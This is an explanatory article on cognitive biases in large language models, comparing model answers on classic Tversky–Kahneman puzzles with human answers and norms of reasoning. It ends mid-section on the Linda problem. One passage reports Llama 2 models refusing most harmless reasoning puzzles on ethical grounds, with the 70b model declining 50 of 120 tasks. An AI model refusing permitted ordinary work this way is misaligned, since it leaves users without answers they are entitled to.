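# Cognitive biases in large language models, and whether they should match people or ideal norms of reasoning

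## What a cognitive bias is, and two ways to score a model's answer

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm, such as a rule of probability. Psychologists have documented such biases since the early 1970s, mostly by giving people short written puzzles and counting the answers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also answer written questions, so since 2022 researchers have tested many of them on the same puzzles, almost unchanged. The models make some of the errors people make, avoid others, and make some that no person makes.

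How much an error matters depends on what the model is for. A market researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs it to reproduce their mistakes as well as their good sense, but a doctor who uses one to check a diagnosis doesn't need it to make human mistakes. The human-likeness target is for a model's answers to match the answers people give, including their errors. The rationality target is for its answers to meet the norms of ideal reasoning, regardless of how people answer.

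### Norms, and how people depart from them

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, defines a cognitive bias as any systematic deviation from norms of rationality in human judgement. A deviation is systematic when most people err in the same direction, so an experimenter can predict the error before asking the question. Guesses at a number that miss in every direction are inaccurate but not biased. A norm of rationality is a standard for how one ought to reason or choose, and tests of language models rely on three: logic, probability and invariance.

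Logic covers which conclusions follow from which premises. For example, if the light is on whenever the alarm is armed, and the light is off, then the alarm is not armed. The other two norms are easiest to explain through the experiments of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who wrote many of the puzzles now used to test models.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, proposed that people judge probabilities and quantities by a few rules of thumb, or heuristics, which usually work well but sometimes cause serious errors. People judge how likely it is that a shy, tidy man is a librarian by how closely he matches their idea of a librarian. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. And they estimate a quantity by starting from an available number and adjusting it, usually too little. In one experiment, subjects watched a wheel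 of fortune land on a number, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for the group that saw 10 and 45% for the group that saw 65. This effect of a previously seen number on an estimate is called anchoring.

Judging by resemblance produces base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is when interpreting evidence for it. Subjects read personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from those of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Some subjects were told that the 100 included 70 engineers, others that it included 30. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits engineers than lawyers. Both groups read the same sketches, so that factor cancels when their odds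 are compared. The odds from the 70-engineer group should therefore be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times those from the 30-engineer group. But the two groups gave nearly the same probabilities. When a sketch held no relevant information, both groups answered one half. With no sketch to read, they used the proportions correctly.

Nobody needed to know whether the man in the sketch really was an engineer. Probability theory seldom fixes the right answer to a single question, since people who know different things may properly give the same event different probabilities. As Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, explain, the theory constrains how probabilities relate to one another. Its simplest constraint is the conjunction rule:

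P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The conjunction fallacy is judging "A and B" to be more probable than A alone or B alone. It is wrong because every case in which both hold is also a case in which each one holds. People make this error when the pair is easier to imagine than one of its parts. One group, asked how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, gave a median estimate of 13.4. Another group, asked about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, gave a median of 4.7, even though these include every seven-letter word ending in "ing". The best-known demonstration of the fallacy, the Linda problem, has since become a favourite test for language models.

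*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) defines invariance as the principle that different descriptions of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman describe it as the assumption of rational choice theory that every theorist accepts, yet people violate it. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the certain option read "400 people will die", only 22 percent of another group chose it. A change of choice when only the description changes is called a framing effect. In a lung-cancer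 problem that Tversky and Kahneman also report, the share preferring radiation to surgery rose from 18 percent when the outcomes were given as survival figures to 44 percent when the same outcomes were given as deaths, and the shift was no smaller among experienced physicians.

The percentages are descriptive data on how people judge and choose, while the rules are normative standards for how they should. Calling something a bias requires both a record of behaviour and a norm to compare it with. Scholars still argue over which norms are right, and Tversky and Kahneman accepted that acting on the most readily available description can be reasonable, given the effort of looking for others.

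### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities also depend on an enormous set of numerical weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), algorithms adjust these weights during training when the model makes mistakes.

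So a model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and the user sees one sampled from them. A setting called temperature controls the sampling. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable tokens more often.

A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a puzzle, it continues as such text tends to continue, perhaps with the solution, perhaps with another puzzle. Developers turn it into an aligned model by training it further on instructions and on judgements of which answers are better. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits these steps with significant recent gains, especially in mathematics, coding and science.

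Later training does not always remove the human errors that a base model may have inherited from human text. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) describes work by Itzhak and colleagues in which later training strengthened some biases, or brought out ones that the base model had not shown. An error that looks human also doesn't show that its cause is human-like. The benchmark *CogBias* (2026) uses "cognitive bias" for a pattern of behaviour that resembles the human one, without making a claim about the underlying process. That is the safe way to read the term when it is applied to a model.

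### Correct or not, human-like or not

Another of the 1974 puzzles shows how to score a single answer. A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. Roughly half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. Over a year, which hospital has more days when over 60 percent of the babies are boys?

The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples stray further from the average. If each birth is treated as a coin toss, the small hospital has about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25. Of the 95 students Tversky and Kahneman asked, 21 chose the smaller hospital, 21 chose the larger, and 53 said "about the same".

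Scoring accuracy alone would treat all wrong answers alike. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, who gave twelve such tasks to seven models, borrowed a finer scheme from Binz and Schulz's earlier work on GPT-3. They scored each response on whether it was correct and whether it was human-like, meaning that it showed either sound reasoning or the error psychologists had documented in people. Here is an invented answer for each combination.

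| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | "The smaller one. With so few births, the share of boys swings more." | "About the same. Half of babies are boys in both places." |
| Not human-like | "The smaller one, because 15 is more than 60 percent of 45." | "Neither. Nine boys out of 15 is less than half, so no such day can occur." |

"About the same" is a human-like error, a wrong answer of the kind people typically give. "Neither" is a non-human-like error, one that people rarely or never give. The answer with the false arithmetic would be marked correct on a multiple-choice test, which is a good reason to read a model's explanation as well as its choice. Sound reasoning followed by the wrong conclusion also counts as a non-human-like error under this scheme.

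The human-like row is a crude measure. It has no clear place for "the larger hospital", which more than a fifth of the students chose, although it is neither correct nor the error the puzzle was written to expose. A bigger problem is that a model could answer "the smaller hospital" with a good explanation in all of a hundred trials and score as human-like every time, even though nearly four in five students got the puzzle wrong. The label means only that people sometimes answer this way. Testing whether a model gives each answer as often as people do requires comparing whole distributions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does this by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each option with the proportions of people who chose it.

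### Two prompts that differ in one detail

The hospital problem has a right answer, but the disease problem doesn't. A cautious person may prefer the certain programme and a bolder person the gamble, and neither choice violates any rule of logic or probability. The only error is to let the preference change with the wording. For questions like this, researchers write two versions of a prompt that differ only in one feature that shouldn't matter, and compare the answers.

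Testing people this way usually takes two groups, because anyone who sees both versions may notice the trick. Researchers can give a model both versions in separate conversations, with nothing carried over between them.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, applies the method to the United Nations question. One prompt opens with a roulette wheel landing on 10, the other with the wheel landing on 65. Each then asks whether the percentage of African countries is larger or smaller than that number, and what the best guess would be. Instead of collecting written guesses, Valencia-Clavijo computes the probability the model gives to each answer from 0% to 100% and rescales the 101 values so that they add up to one. The average guess is then

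0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 100 × p₁₀₀

where p₂, for instance, is the rescaled probability of "2%". Subtracting the average under the low number from the average under the high number gives the shift.

The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose a model's average answer is 30 after the wheel shows 10 and 38 after it shows 65. The shift is +8, in the same direction as in people, though well short of the 20 points between the medians in the original experiment. A model with the two averages swapped has a shift of −8. It departs from the norm by the same amount but moves away from the anchor, which is a non-human-like error. Reporting only the size of the gap between the two prompts would not distinguish these models. Valencia-Clavijo therefore codes each result as a positive shift, a negative shift or no shift.

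A model that shows zero shift on a paired test meets the norm of invariance, but this rules out only one fault. A model that answers "50%" to everything would also show zero shift. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argued that a person who believes tails is "due" after a run of heads can hold perfectly consistent probabilities and still be wrong about coins.

A model can show the same bias as people but to a very different degree. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 54 models with downloadable weights on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. One was the Stroop task, in which the subject names a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different colour. Conflict between word and colour lowered human accuracy from 97.6 to 92.5 percent. It lowered the models' average from 92.6 to 55.5 percent, a drop about seven times as large, so saying only that these models show the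 same effect as people would be badly misleading. The comparison is loose because the text version has no time limit and replaces coloured ink with a written label, but those changes hardly make the task harder.

### What changes when the subject is a model

A student in 1974 had almost certainly never seen the hospital problem, but a language model's training text very likely includes it, along with the solution and decades of commentary. Contamination is the presence of a test, or of discussion of it, in a model's training text. Sometimes the answers show signs of it. When Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave GPT-4 the classic wording of the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle about whether to switch doors, its answers named the puzzle in nine of ten runs. They also cite Binz and Schulz's finding that small changes of wording could sharply lower GPT-3's performance, and suspect that the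 original problems were in GPT-3's training text.

Contamination could make a model look more rational than it is, but it could equally make it look more human, because the articles that give the right answer also describe the usual wrong one at length. Researchers respond by altering the puzzles. Valencia-Clavijo kept the question about African countries as a check on the method but left it out of the rankings. The rankings are based on other groups of countries and partly on other pairs of numbers, always 55 apart. Changing a puzzle's details helps, though a model may still recognise its form.

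The other difference is that a model can start afresh each time it is asked the same question, whereas a person would remember the earlier answers. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave every model each task ten times at the default settings, rather than setting the temperature to zero, which would have hidden how much the answers vary. Hou and colleagues set it to zero and took one response per step. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tests eight biases using many rewordings of scenarios that psychologists had written. It draws on more than 2.8 million responses, but these come from 45 models, so it still has only 45 subjects.

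A spread of answers also means something different for a model than for a group of people. When 72 percent of people choose the certain programme, the percentage reflects disagreement between people, each of whom may be firm in their choice. A model that chooses it in 72 of 100 runs is giving different answers to the same question in the same words. That looks like a defect under the rationality target, but it may be exactly the right behaviour if the aim is to simulate a population.

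Tversky and Kahneman concluded in 1986 that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate." They were writing about theories, but the same conflict applies to a model's answers. A model that answered the hospital problem like the students of 1974 would say "about the same" in more than half of its runs, while a model that met the norm would never say it. A model can both match people and meet the norm only where people reason well, so the question is which it should do where they err.

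## Human errors, other errors and inconsistency on batteries of classic puzzles

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Binz and Schulz (2022) ran one of the earliest batteries in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. They gave twelve classic puzzles to a single model, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. They set the temperature to zero, so the model gave one fixed answer to each puzzle. Where a puzzle offered only the correct answer and the usual human mistake, they added a third option that was neither.

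GPT-3 got six puzzles right, and its six mistakes were all ones that people make. It rated the two hospitals about equal, committed the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem, and failed all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which are short sums with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. GPT-3 answered, as many people do, that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

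GPT-3 did better than most people on psychologist Peter Wason's card task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the solver must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4, but GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

Binz and Schulz then changed some details of the puzzles. When they listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K, which is neither the right answer nor the common mistake. It had used the base rates roughly correctly in a puzzle about a taxi accident in a city where 15 percent of cabs were blue and 85 percent were green, but when they asked how likely it was that the cab was black, it answered 20 percent. When they changed the bat-and-ball puzzle to say that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, it still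 priced the ball at 10 cents. The order of the cards doesn't matter to anyone who has solved the card task, so GPT-3's perfect score for human-likeness was probably due largely to having seen the original puzzles.

Binz and Schulz also ran experiments that a program generates trial by trial, so the training text is unlikely to have contained them word for word. In a game of choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, GPT-3 lost less than people did overall, but unlike people, it didn't try the less familiar option more often when many turns remained. In a test of causal reasoning about substances in wine casks, it made the same predictions whichever causal structure the prompt described, a mistake that differs from the ones people make.

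To deal with contamination, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test and 50 new questions that contain a hidden false premise. They tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the solver has to say when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, the tempting one is 30, and they classed any other answer as atypical.

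The early models' answers were mostly atypical (GPT-1 replied "a lot"). Two of the smaller GPT-3 models got 15 percent right, nearly all on one type of puzzle where repeating the most common number in the question happens to give the answer. The largest GPT-3 models could follow the questions well enough to be misled, and between 70 and 90 percent of their answers were the tempting wrong ones, compared with 55 percent for people. This changed abruptly with ChatGPT. The GPT-3.5 version got 59 percent right and the GPT-4 version 96 percent, compared with 38 percent for people. Most of ChatGPT's answers worked through the sum in writing, but that can't fully explain the improvement, since the GPT-4 version still got 88 percent right when the prompt told it not to explain its answers.

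The remaining errors had also changed. The GPT-3.5 version gave the tempting answer 15 percent of the time and was wrong in other ways about 26 percent of the time, while the GPT-4 version never gave the tempting answer. So on these puzzles, the typical human mistake appeared when models became able to follow the question and had mostly disappeared by the time they could answer it.

### Seven models, twelve tasks, ten runs

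Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested a wider range of models and also found that most errors were not human-like. They gave each model nine classic puzzles and three versions reworded to make them easier for people. Each model did all twelve tasks ten times, producing 120 answers, which divide as follows.

| Model | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, faulty reasoning | Human-like error | Other error | No answer |
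|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83 | 14 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 66 | 12 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Bard | 43 | 28 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 5 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70b | 18 | 6 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 2 13b | 6 | 23 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7b | 3 | 23 | 20 | 73 | 1 |

GPT-4 gave a correct answer with sound reasoning 69.2 percent of the time. Llama 2 7b, the smallest of three models from Meta, was wrong 77.5 percent of the time. The seven models gave 419 wrong answers in total, and 80 of these, or about one in five, were the mistake that psychologists had documented. Without the Llama models, that share rises to 29 percent (56 of 192).

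Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, failed in different ways on two versions of the same task. On the original card task, it made the usual human mistake in all ten runs. On the easier version, where the solver must turn over two of four items called Letter 1 to Letter 4, it was wrong in all ten runs, but never in the way people usually are. In one run, its explanation correctly concluded that Letters 3 and 4 both needed turning, but its answer began and ended by naming only Letter 4. A person who had just worked out that both were necessary would be unlikely to do that. Forty of the 419 wrong answers likewise combined correct reasoning with an incorrect conclusion.

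Faulty reasoning is easier to miss when the answer is correct. In the high school problem, a school runs two programmes, one with 65 percent boys and one with 45 percent, and a visitor walks into a random class and finds 55 percent boys. People tend to guess that the class belongs to the programme where boys are the majority. The other programme is very slightly more likely, because the share of boys varies a little more between classes when the average is closer to one half. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each gave the correct answer in all ten runs, but never with sound reasoning. This puzzle accounted for ten of GPT-4's fourteen correct answers with faulty reasoning.

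The 50 missing answers from Llama 2 70b were mostly refusals. The two smaller Llama 2 models had also refused most tasks on ethical grounds until Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi removed a default safety prompt, and the largest model behaved as if that prompt were built in. Refusing to answer the Linda problem is a failure of some kind, but it isn't an error in reasoning about probability.

### Larger batteries and what they count as bias

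Later batteries replaced a dozen famous puzzles with thousands of generated ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 30,000 pairs of prompts. Every pair concerns a manager's decision. In an anchoring pair, for example, a marketing manager must choose what percentage of a budget to spend on a promotion, and one version first includes the question of whether the manager intends to spend more than 87 percent. Each pair's score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the model's answer shifts the way people's answers do.

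Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models, and nearly all the average scores were positive. The two clear exceptions, where the models leaned towards change, were status-quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) and the disposition effect (investors' habit of selling winners and keeping losers).

Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relation between how biased a model was and how large or capable it was. That finding is somewhat doubtful because they ranked models by the average size of the bias score, ignoring its sign. A program that picks options at random gets 0.54 on this measure, while the real models score between 0.32 and 0.41. Random choice has no bias in any direction, so the measure must reflect noise as well as bias. A capable model with steady human-like biases could get the same score as a weak one that answers erratically. The smallest Llama model,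 for example, looked surprisingly unbiased, but it had failed to choose any option in 33 percent of cases.

*The Bias is in the Details* tested 45 models and reports average rates of answers consistent with a bias ranging from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. Larger models did better, though most of the improvement came below 32 billion weights. The scoring program labels each answer biased, unbiased or unrelated, and counts anything not labelled biased as resistance, so an irrelevant answer improves a model's score.

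Its definitions of bias are a bigger problem, because they count some reasonable choices as errors. Some of its example questions do have a wrong answer. For instance, a patient who chooses a surgeon with an 83 percent success rate over an equally qualified one with an 11 percent mortality rate has picked the worse surgeon. But others have no wrong answer. One offers a sure 100 coins or a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50, and taking the sure 100 is counted as bias because the gamble is worth 150 on average. Consistent choice doesn't require maximising the average number of coins, so caution is no more an error here than in the disease problem.

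Another example introduces an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt, and asks which is the therapist. The supposedly unbiased answer is that either is equally likely. But there is one of each, so the base rates are equal and, by Bayes' rule, the answer depends on the evidence of their clothes. If electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, the person in dress trousers is probably the therapist. That guess can fairly be called a stereotype, and there may be good reasons for a model not to make it, but it isn't an error of probability. Models did badly on this category, with GPT-4.1 resisting the bias in only 53 percent of instances, compared with 82 percent overall. Some of that gap may come from models getting the probability right.

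*CogBias* uses only tasks with a computable correct answer, which avoids some of these disputes. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on four families of bias. The largest effects came from the order of the options and had little to do with the biases Tversky and Kahneman studied. On opinion questions the models picked the first option 77 to 79 percent of the time, where chance would give 36.8 percent, and when they compared two items, their choice depended on the order in 30 to 66 percent of cases. Shifts on the judgement tasks, which come from Malberg and colleagues' collection, were only 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. A preference for the first option can obscure shifts of that size in any multiple-choice battery. Malberg and colleagues guarded against this by reversing the options in half of their tests.

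Telling the models to ignore position greatly reduced their tendency to pick the first option. But similar warnings about judgement biases lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, so the same kind of prompt can reduce one family of biases and make another worse.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 169 people, in English, Hebrew and Russian. They set Wason's task at an airport, where passengers flying abroad must show a passport. One passenger is flying to London, one is flying to Boston, one presents a passport and one presents an identity card. The agent needs to check the passenger flying to London and the one with the identity card.

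People got this right 19 percent of the time in English, 29 percent in Hebrew and 49 percent in Russian. Claude and Gemini scored between 95 and 100 percent in every language. GPT-4o scored about 85 percent in English and 88 in Hebrew, but only 45 in Russian, slightly below the Russian-speaking participants, a drop that testing in English alone would not have shown.

The same three models were erratic on questions about word frequency. GPT-4o correctly chose "no" in 2 of 58 runs when asked whether "yes" or "no" is more common in English, while 28 percent of people did. In Russian, where the word for "yes" is more common, it was right in 49 of 53 runs. A lean towards "yes" would produce both figures, but it doesn't fully explain the model's answers, because GPT-4o mostly chose "no" in Hebrew.

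Two features of the design limit what the comparison can show. Grander and colleagues told the models, but not the people, to ignore any knowledge of well-known puzzles and psychological instruments, which hints fairly strongly at the kind of question to come. They also ran each model once for every human participant, then treated 58 runs of one model as 58 subjects when testing the differences. The repeated runs show how GPT-4o answers a particular wording in a particular language, and that its Russian result isn't due to chance in a few runs. Finding out whether it generally reasons worse in Russian would require testing it on more puzzles rather than running the same ones more times.

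Results on newer models don't yet show a clear trend. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 of Malberg and colleagues' items, five for each of six biases. Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing course) went in the opposite direction in all seven models, although with five items per bias, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. Kraishan suggests that training models to sound rational may have pushed them past neutral.

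These reversals may instead result from how Kraishan calculates the scores. The usual formula in Malberg and colleagues subtracts the answer to the manipulated prompt from the answer to the plain one, then multiplies by a parameter of +1 or −1 that sets the direction. Kraishan takes that parameter from the benchmark but does the subtraction the other way round. Unless Kraishan also flipped the parameter, human-like shifts would come out negative for every bias that the usual formula covers. Someone could check this quickly using the released data. Until then, the reversals are weak evidence that newer models have non-human-like biases.

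The most recent battery, Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, includes GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It covers anchoring, hindsight, base rates, conjunctions and preselected defaults, mostly with newly written items. A typical base-rate item gives a condition that 10 percent of cases have, and a test that detects 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. After a positive result the right answer is 50 percent:

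(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Jhang reports that models that can do such sums almost perfectly can still be swayed by how a question is worded. The effects were mostly small. Of 45 directional tests that Jhang fixed before collecting the data, 11 came out as predicted, and only one exceeded the size that Jhang had set in advance as meaningful. Asking for several weighted guesses instead of one, which can help people, did not always help the models. In a follow-up experiment, asking them to attach weights to their guesses raised the average error on Bayesian problems by 2.75 percentage points.

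### Whether the task measures the same thing

A psychologist who gives someone the card task can safely assume that the person can read, remembers the question, understands what turning over a card means, and hasn't memorised the answer. A wrong answer then points to the person's reasoning. None of these assumptions is safe for a model, and the batteries contain several cases where they fail.

The plainest example comes from Hou and colleagues, whose battery includes digit span, in which the subject repeats a list of digits forwards or backwards. This tests memory in people, but the model's input contains the list throughout, so the model doesn't need to remember it as a person would. The average model repeated 75 percent of nine-digit lists forwards without a mistake, compared with 33 percent for people, but only 61 percent of three-digit lists backwards, compared with 96 percent for people.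 People find long lists hard because they forget, so the model's errors in reversing three visible digits must have another cause.

In another of their tasks, the subject watches a series of letters and reports when the current one matches the letter two places back. Both people and models sometimes respond wrongly to a "lure", a letter that matches at the wrong distance. Recording only these errors would have made the models look human-like, but they also reported a match for 33 percent of ordinary letters that matched nothing relevant, compared with 7 percent for people.

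The reworded puzzles in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi support the same conclusion. People do better on the easier versions, so the models should too if they found the tasks hard for the same reasons. They did so only on the puzzle about what a positive AIDS test implies, and even there the Llama models did not. GPT-4 answered the original card task correctly nine times out of ten, but the version meant to help only six times. Familiarity with the original wording would explain the drop, but then the original score partly measured familiarity.

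Some researchers argue for species-fair comparisons, which adapt each test to the subject so that a failure reflects a missing ability and not an awkward format. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reject this for their purpose, arguing that models exist to produce human-like language, so human tests are the right ones. Such tests can show whether a model's answers resemble people's, but a wrong answer isn't enough to identify a particular flaw in reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues were more careful about drawing that inference. In one trick question, they asked who designed the Sagrada Família but put the church in the wrong city. When a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", they reset it and asked where the church was. They counted the original answer as falling for the trick only if the model gave the right city, since a model without that information couldn't have overlooked the mistake.

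There is also evidence that some errors have a common form. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles from more than a thousand people and several reasoning models. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle correctly, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong answer exactly.

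The method found at least one program that reproduced the error for about half of the errors, human and machine. On one set of puzzles, the programs that matched people's mistakes were 19 percent shorter than the correct ones, while the same editing procedure shortened correct answers by only 5 percent, so people had apparently settled for simpler rules. About a fifth of the human errors that the method could reproduce fitted only some of the examples. The reasoning models' errors also showed both tendencies, and the amount of reasoning effort predicted how strong they were.

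This is a good reason not to generalise the 2024 finding that most errors are not human-like to all models and tasks, but it's weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. The method can only find errors a few edits away from the correct program, so the other half could be as strange as Bard's. LeGris and colleagues also note that a program matching an answer doesn't describe how the solver arrived at it. And almost any limited problem-solver would settle for a simple rule that fits some of the evidence.

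*CogBias* studies the mechanism more directly, using the activations of its two open models, which are the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. It compares prompts that recommend a mental shortcut with prompts that warn against it. A simple classifier could use the activations to tell which kind of prompt a model had read, with 97.8 percent accuracy on average, which isn't surprising because the prompts give different advice. Shifting the activations away from the "recommend" pattern reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. For Qwen, though, the shift that targeted judgement biases also lowered scores on other benchmarks by up to 19 percentage points, which suggests that it affected a good deal more than the bias.

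### Whether variation between runs is irrational

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi regard inconsistency as a form of irrationality, separate from wrong answers. GPT-4 answered seven of their twelve tasks correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. It answered the original AIDS puzzle correctly five times out of ten. That much variation would be unusual in a person answering the same question repeatedly in one afternoon.

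Some of this is simply sampling. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer and 0.4 to a wrong one. At a temperature of 1 it is right in about six runs out of ten, and at zero it is right every time, although its weights are the same in both cases. If it assigned 0.4 to the right answer, a temperature of zero would make it perfectly consistent and always wrong. So consistency between runs depends partly on a setting that the user controls, and it isn't much of a virtue by itself. (When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the calculation is messier, because one unlucky word early on can send the whole argument off course.)

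Repeated sampling separates systematic error from noise. If a model is right in 60 percent of independent runs, the majority answer across eleven runs is right about 75 percent of the time, and that figure approaches 100 percent with more runs. The wrong answers are noise, which averaging removes. If the model is right in only 40 percent of runs, the majority answer is right about 25 percent of the time, and more runs lower that figure further. Here the error is systematic, and the word "bias" should refer to this kind of error. Ten runs are often too few to distinguish the two cases, since six correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

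A model that gets a question with a provable answer wrong four times in ten is unreliable, whatever the cause, because a user typically asks only once. But the data don't show that the model is less consistent than people. The psychologists' subjects answered each puzzle once, so we don't know how often the same student, with no memory of the first attempt, would have given a different answer to the hospital problem on a second.

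Sampling can also make a model appear to violate a norm when a test compares two answers. Jhang asks how likely it is that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, drives a long-haul truck, and separately how likely it is that he drives one and belongs to a birdwatching club. If a model's estimates for both are around 2 percent and vary by a percentage point between calls, the conjunction will often get the higher estimate even without a conjunction fallacy. Jhang therefore also asks for all the probabilities in a single call. This removes the variation between calls, but it puts the statements together, so the model can use the fact that one contains the other.

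Averaging repeated answers before comparing them is a less demanding remedy. Kraishan ran each version of each prompt ten times and compared the means, which cuts the random part of the error to about a third of what it would be with a single run. Anchoring still appeared in all seven models, so at least that bias is not just random variation.

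## The Linda problem, from GPT-3 to GPT-5

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared a lot about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Which of these two statements is more probable?

(a) Linda is a bank teller.

(b) Linda is both a bank teller and an active feminist.

The answer is (a), because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose Linda has a 5 percent chance of being a bank teller, and a 90 percent chance of being an active feminist if she is one. Then the probability of (b) is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5 percent. Even if she were certain to be a feminist, the two options would be equally likely. Yet when Tversky and Kahneman gave this version to 142 students, 85 percent chose (b).

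They argued that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the statement fit her better while making it less probable. Some students ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, and others ranked them by how well she fitted each one. The two groups' average ranks correlated at 0.98. Training in statistics didn't help with this eight-statement version, as 85 percent of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller.

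### What people take the question to mean

Seeing "Linda is a bank teller" next to option (b), the students may have taken it to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case preferring (b) is no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking a new group to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives people no reason to read the first one so narrowly. Of this group, 82 percent still rated (b) higher. When the first statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, the figure was 57 percent. So the narrow reading probably accounts for some of the errors, but not most of them.

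Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, object instead to the word "probable", which in everyday speech can also mean plausible or credible. Listeners normally assume that what they are told is relevant. The description of Linda is irrelevant if the question is about mathematical probability, so people reasonably conclude that it is about something else. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule, then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know the German word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation. The students gave their explanations after the ranking, so some may have been describing how they had just answered.

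People also make the error when nobody mentions probability, so misunderstanding the word "probable" can't explain every case. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent chose the feminist bank teller. In another experiment, students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could win $25 if the sequence they picked turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One choice was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65 percent of those playing for real money chose the longer one, presumably because it had more green.

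Both explanations could apply to a language model. A model trained on text in which "probable" often means "plausible" might choose (b) for the reason Hertwig and Gigerenzer give, without misjudging any probability.

### Changing the names and the details

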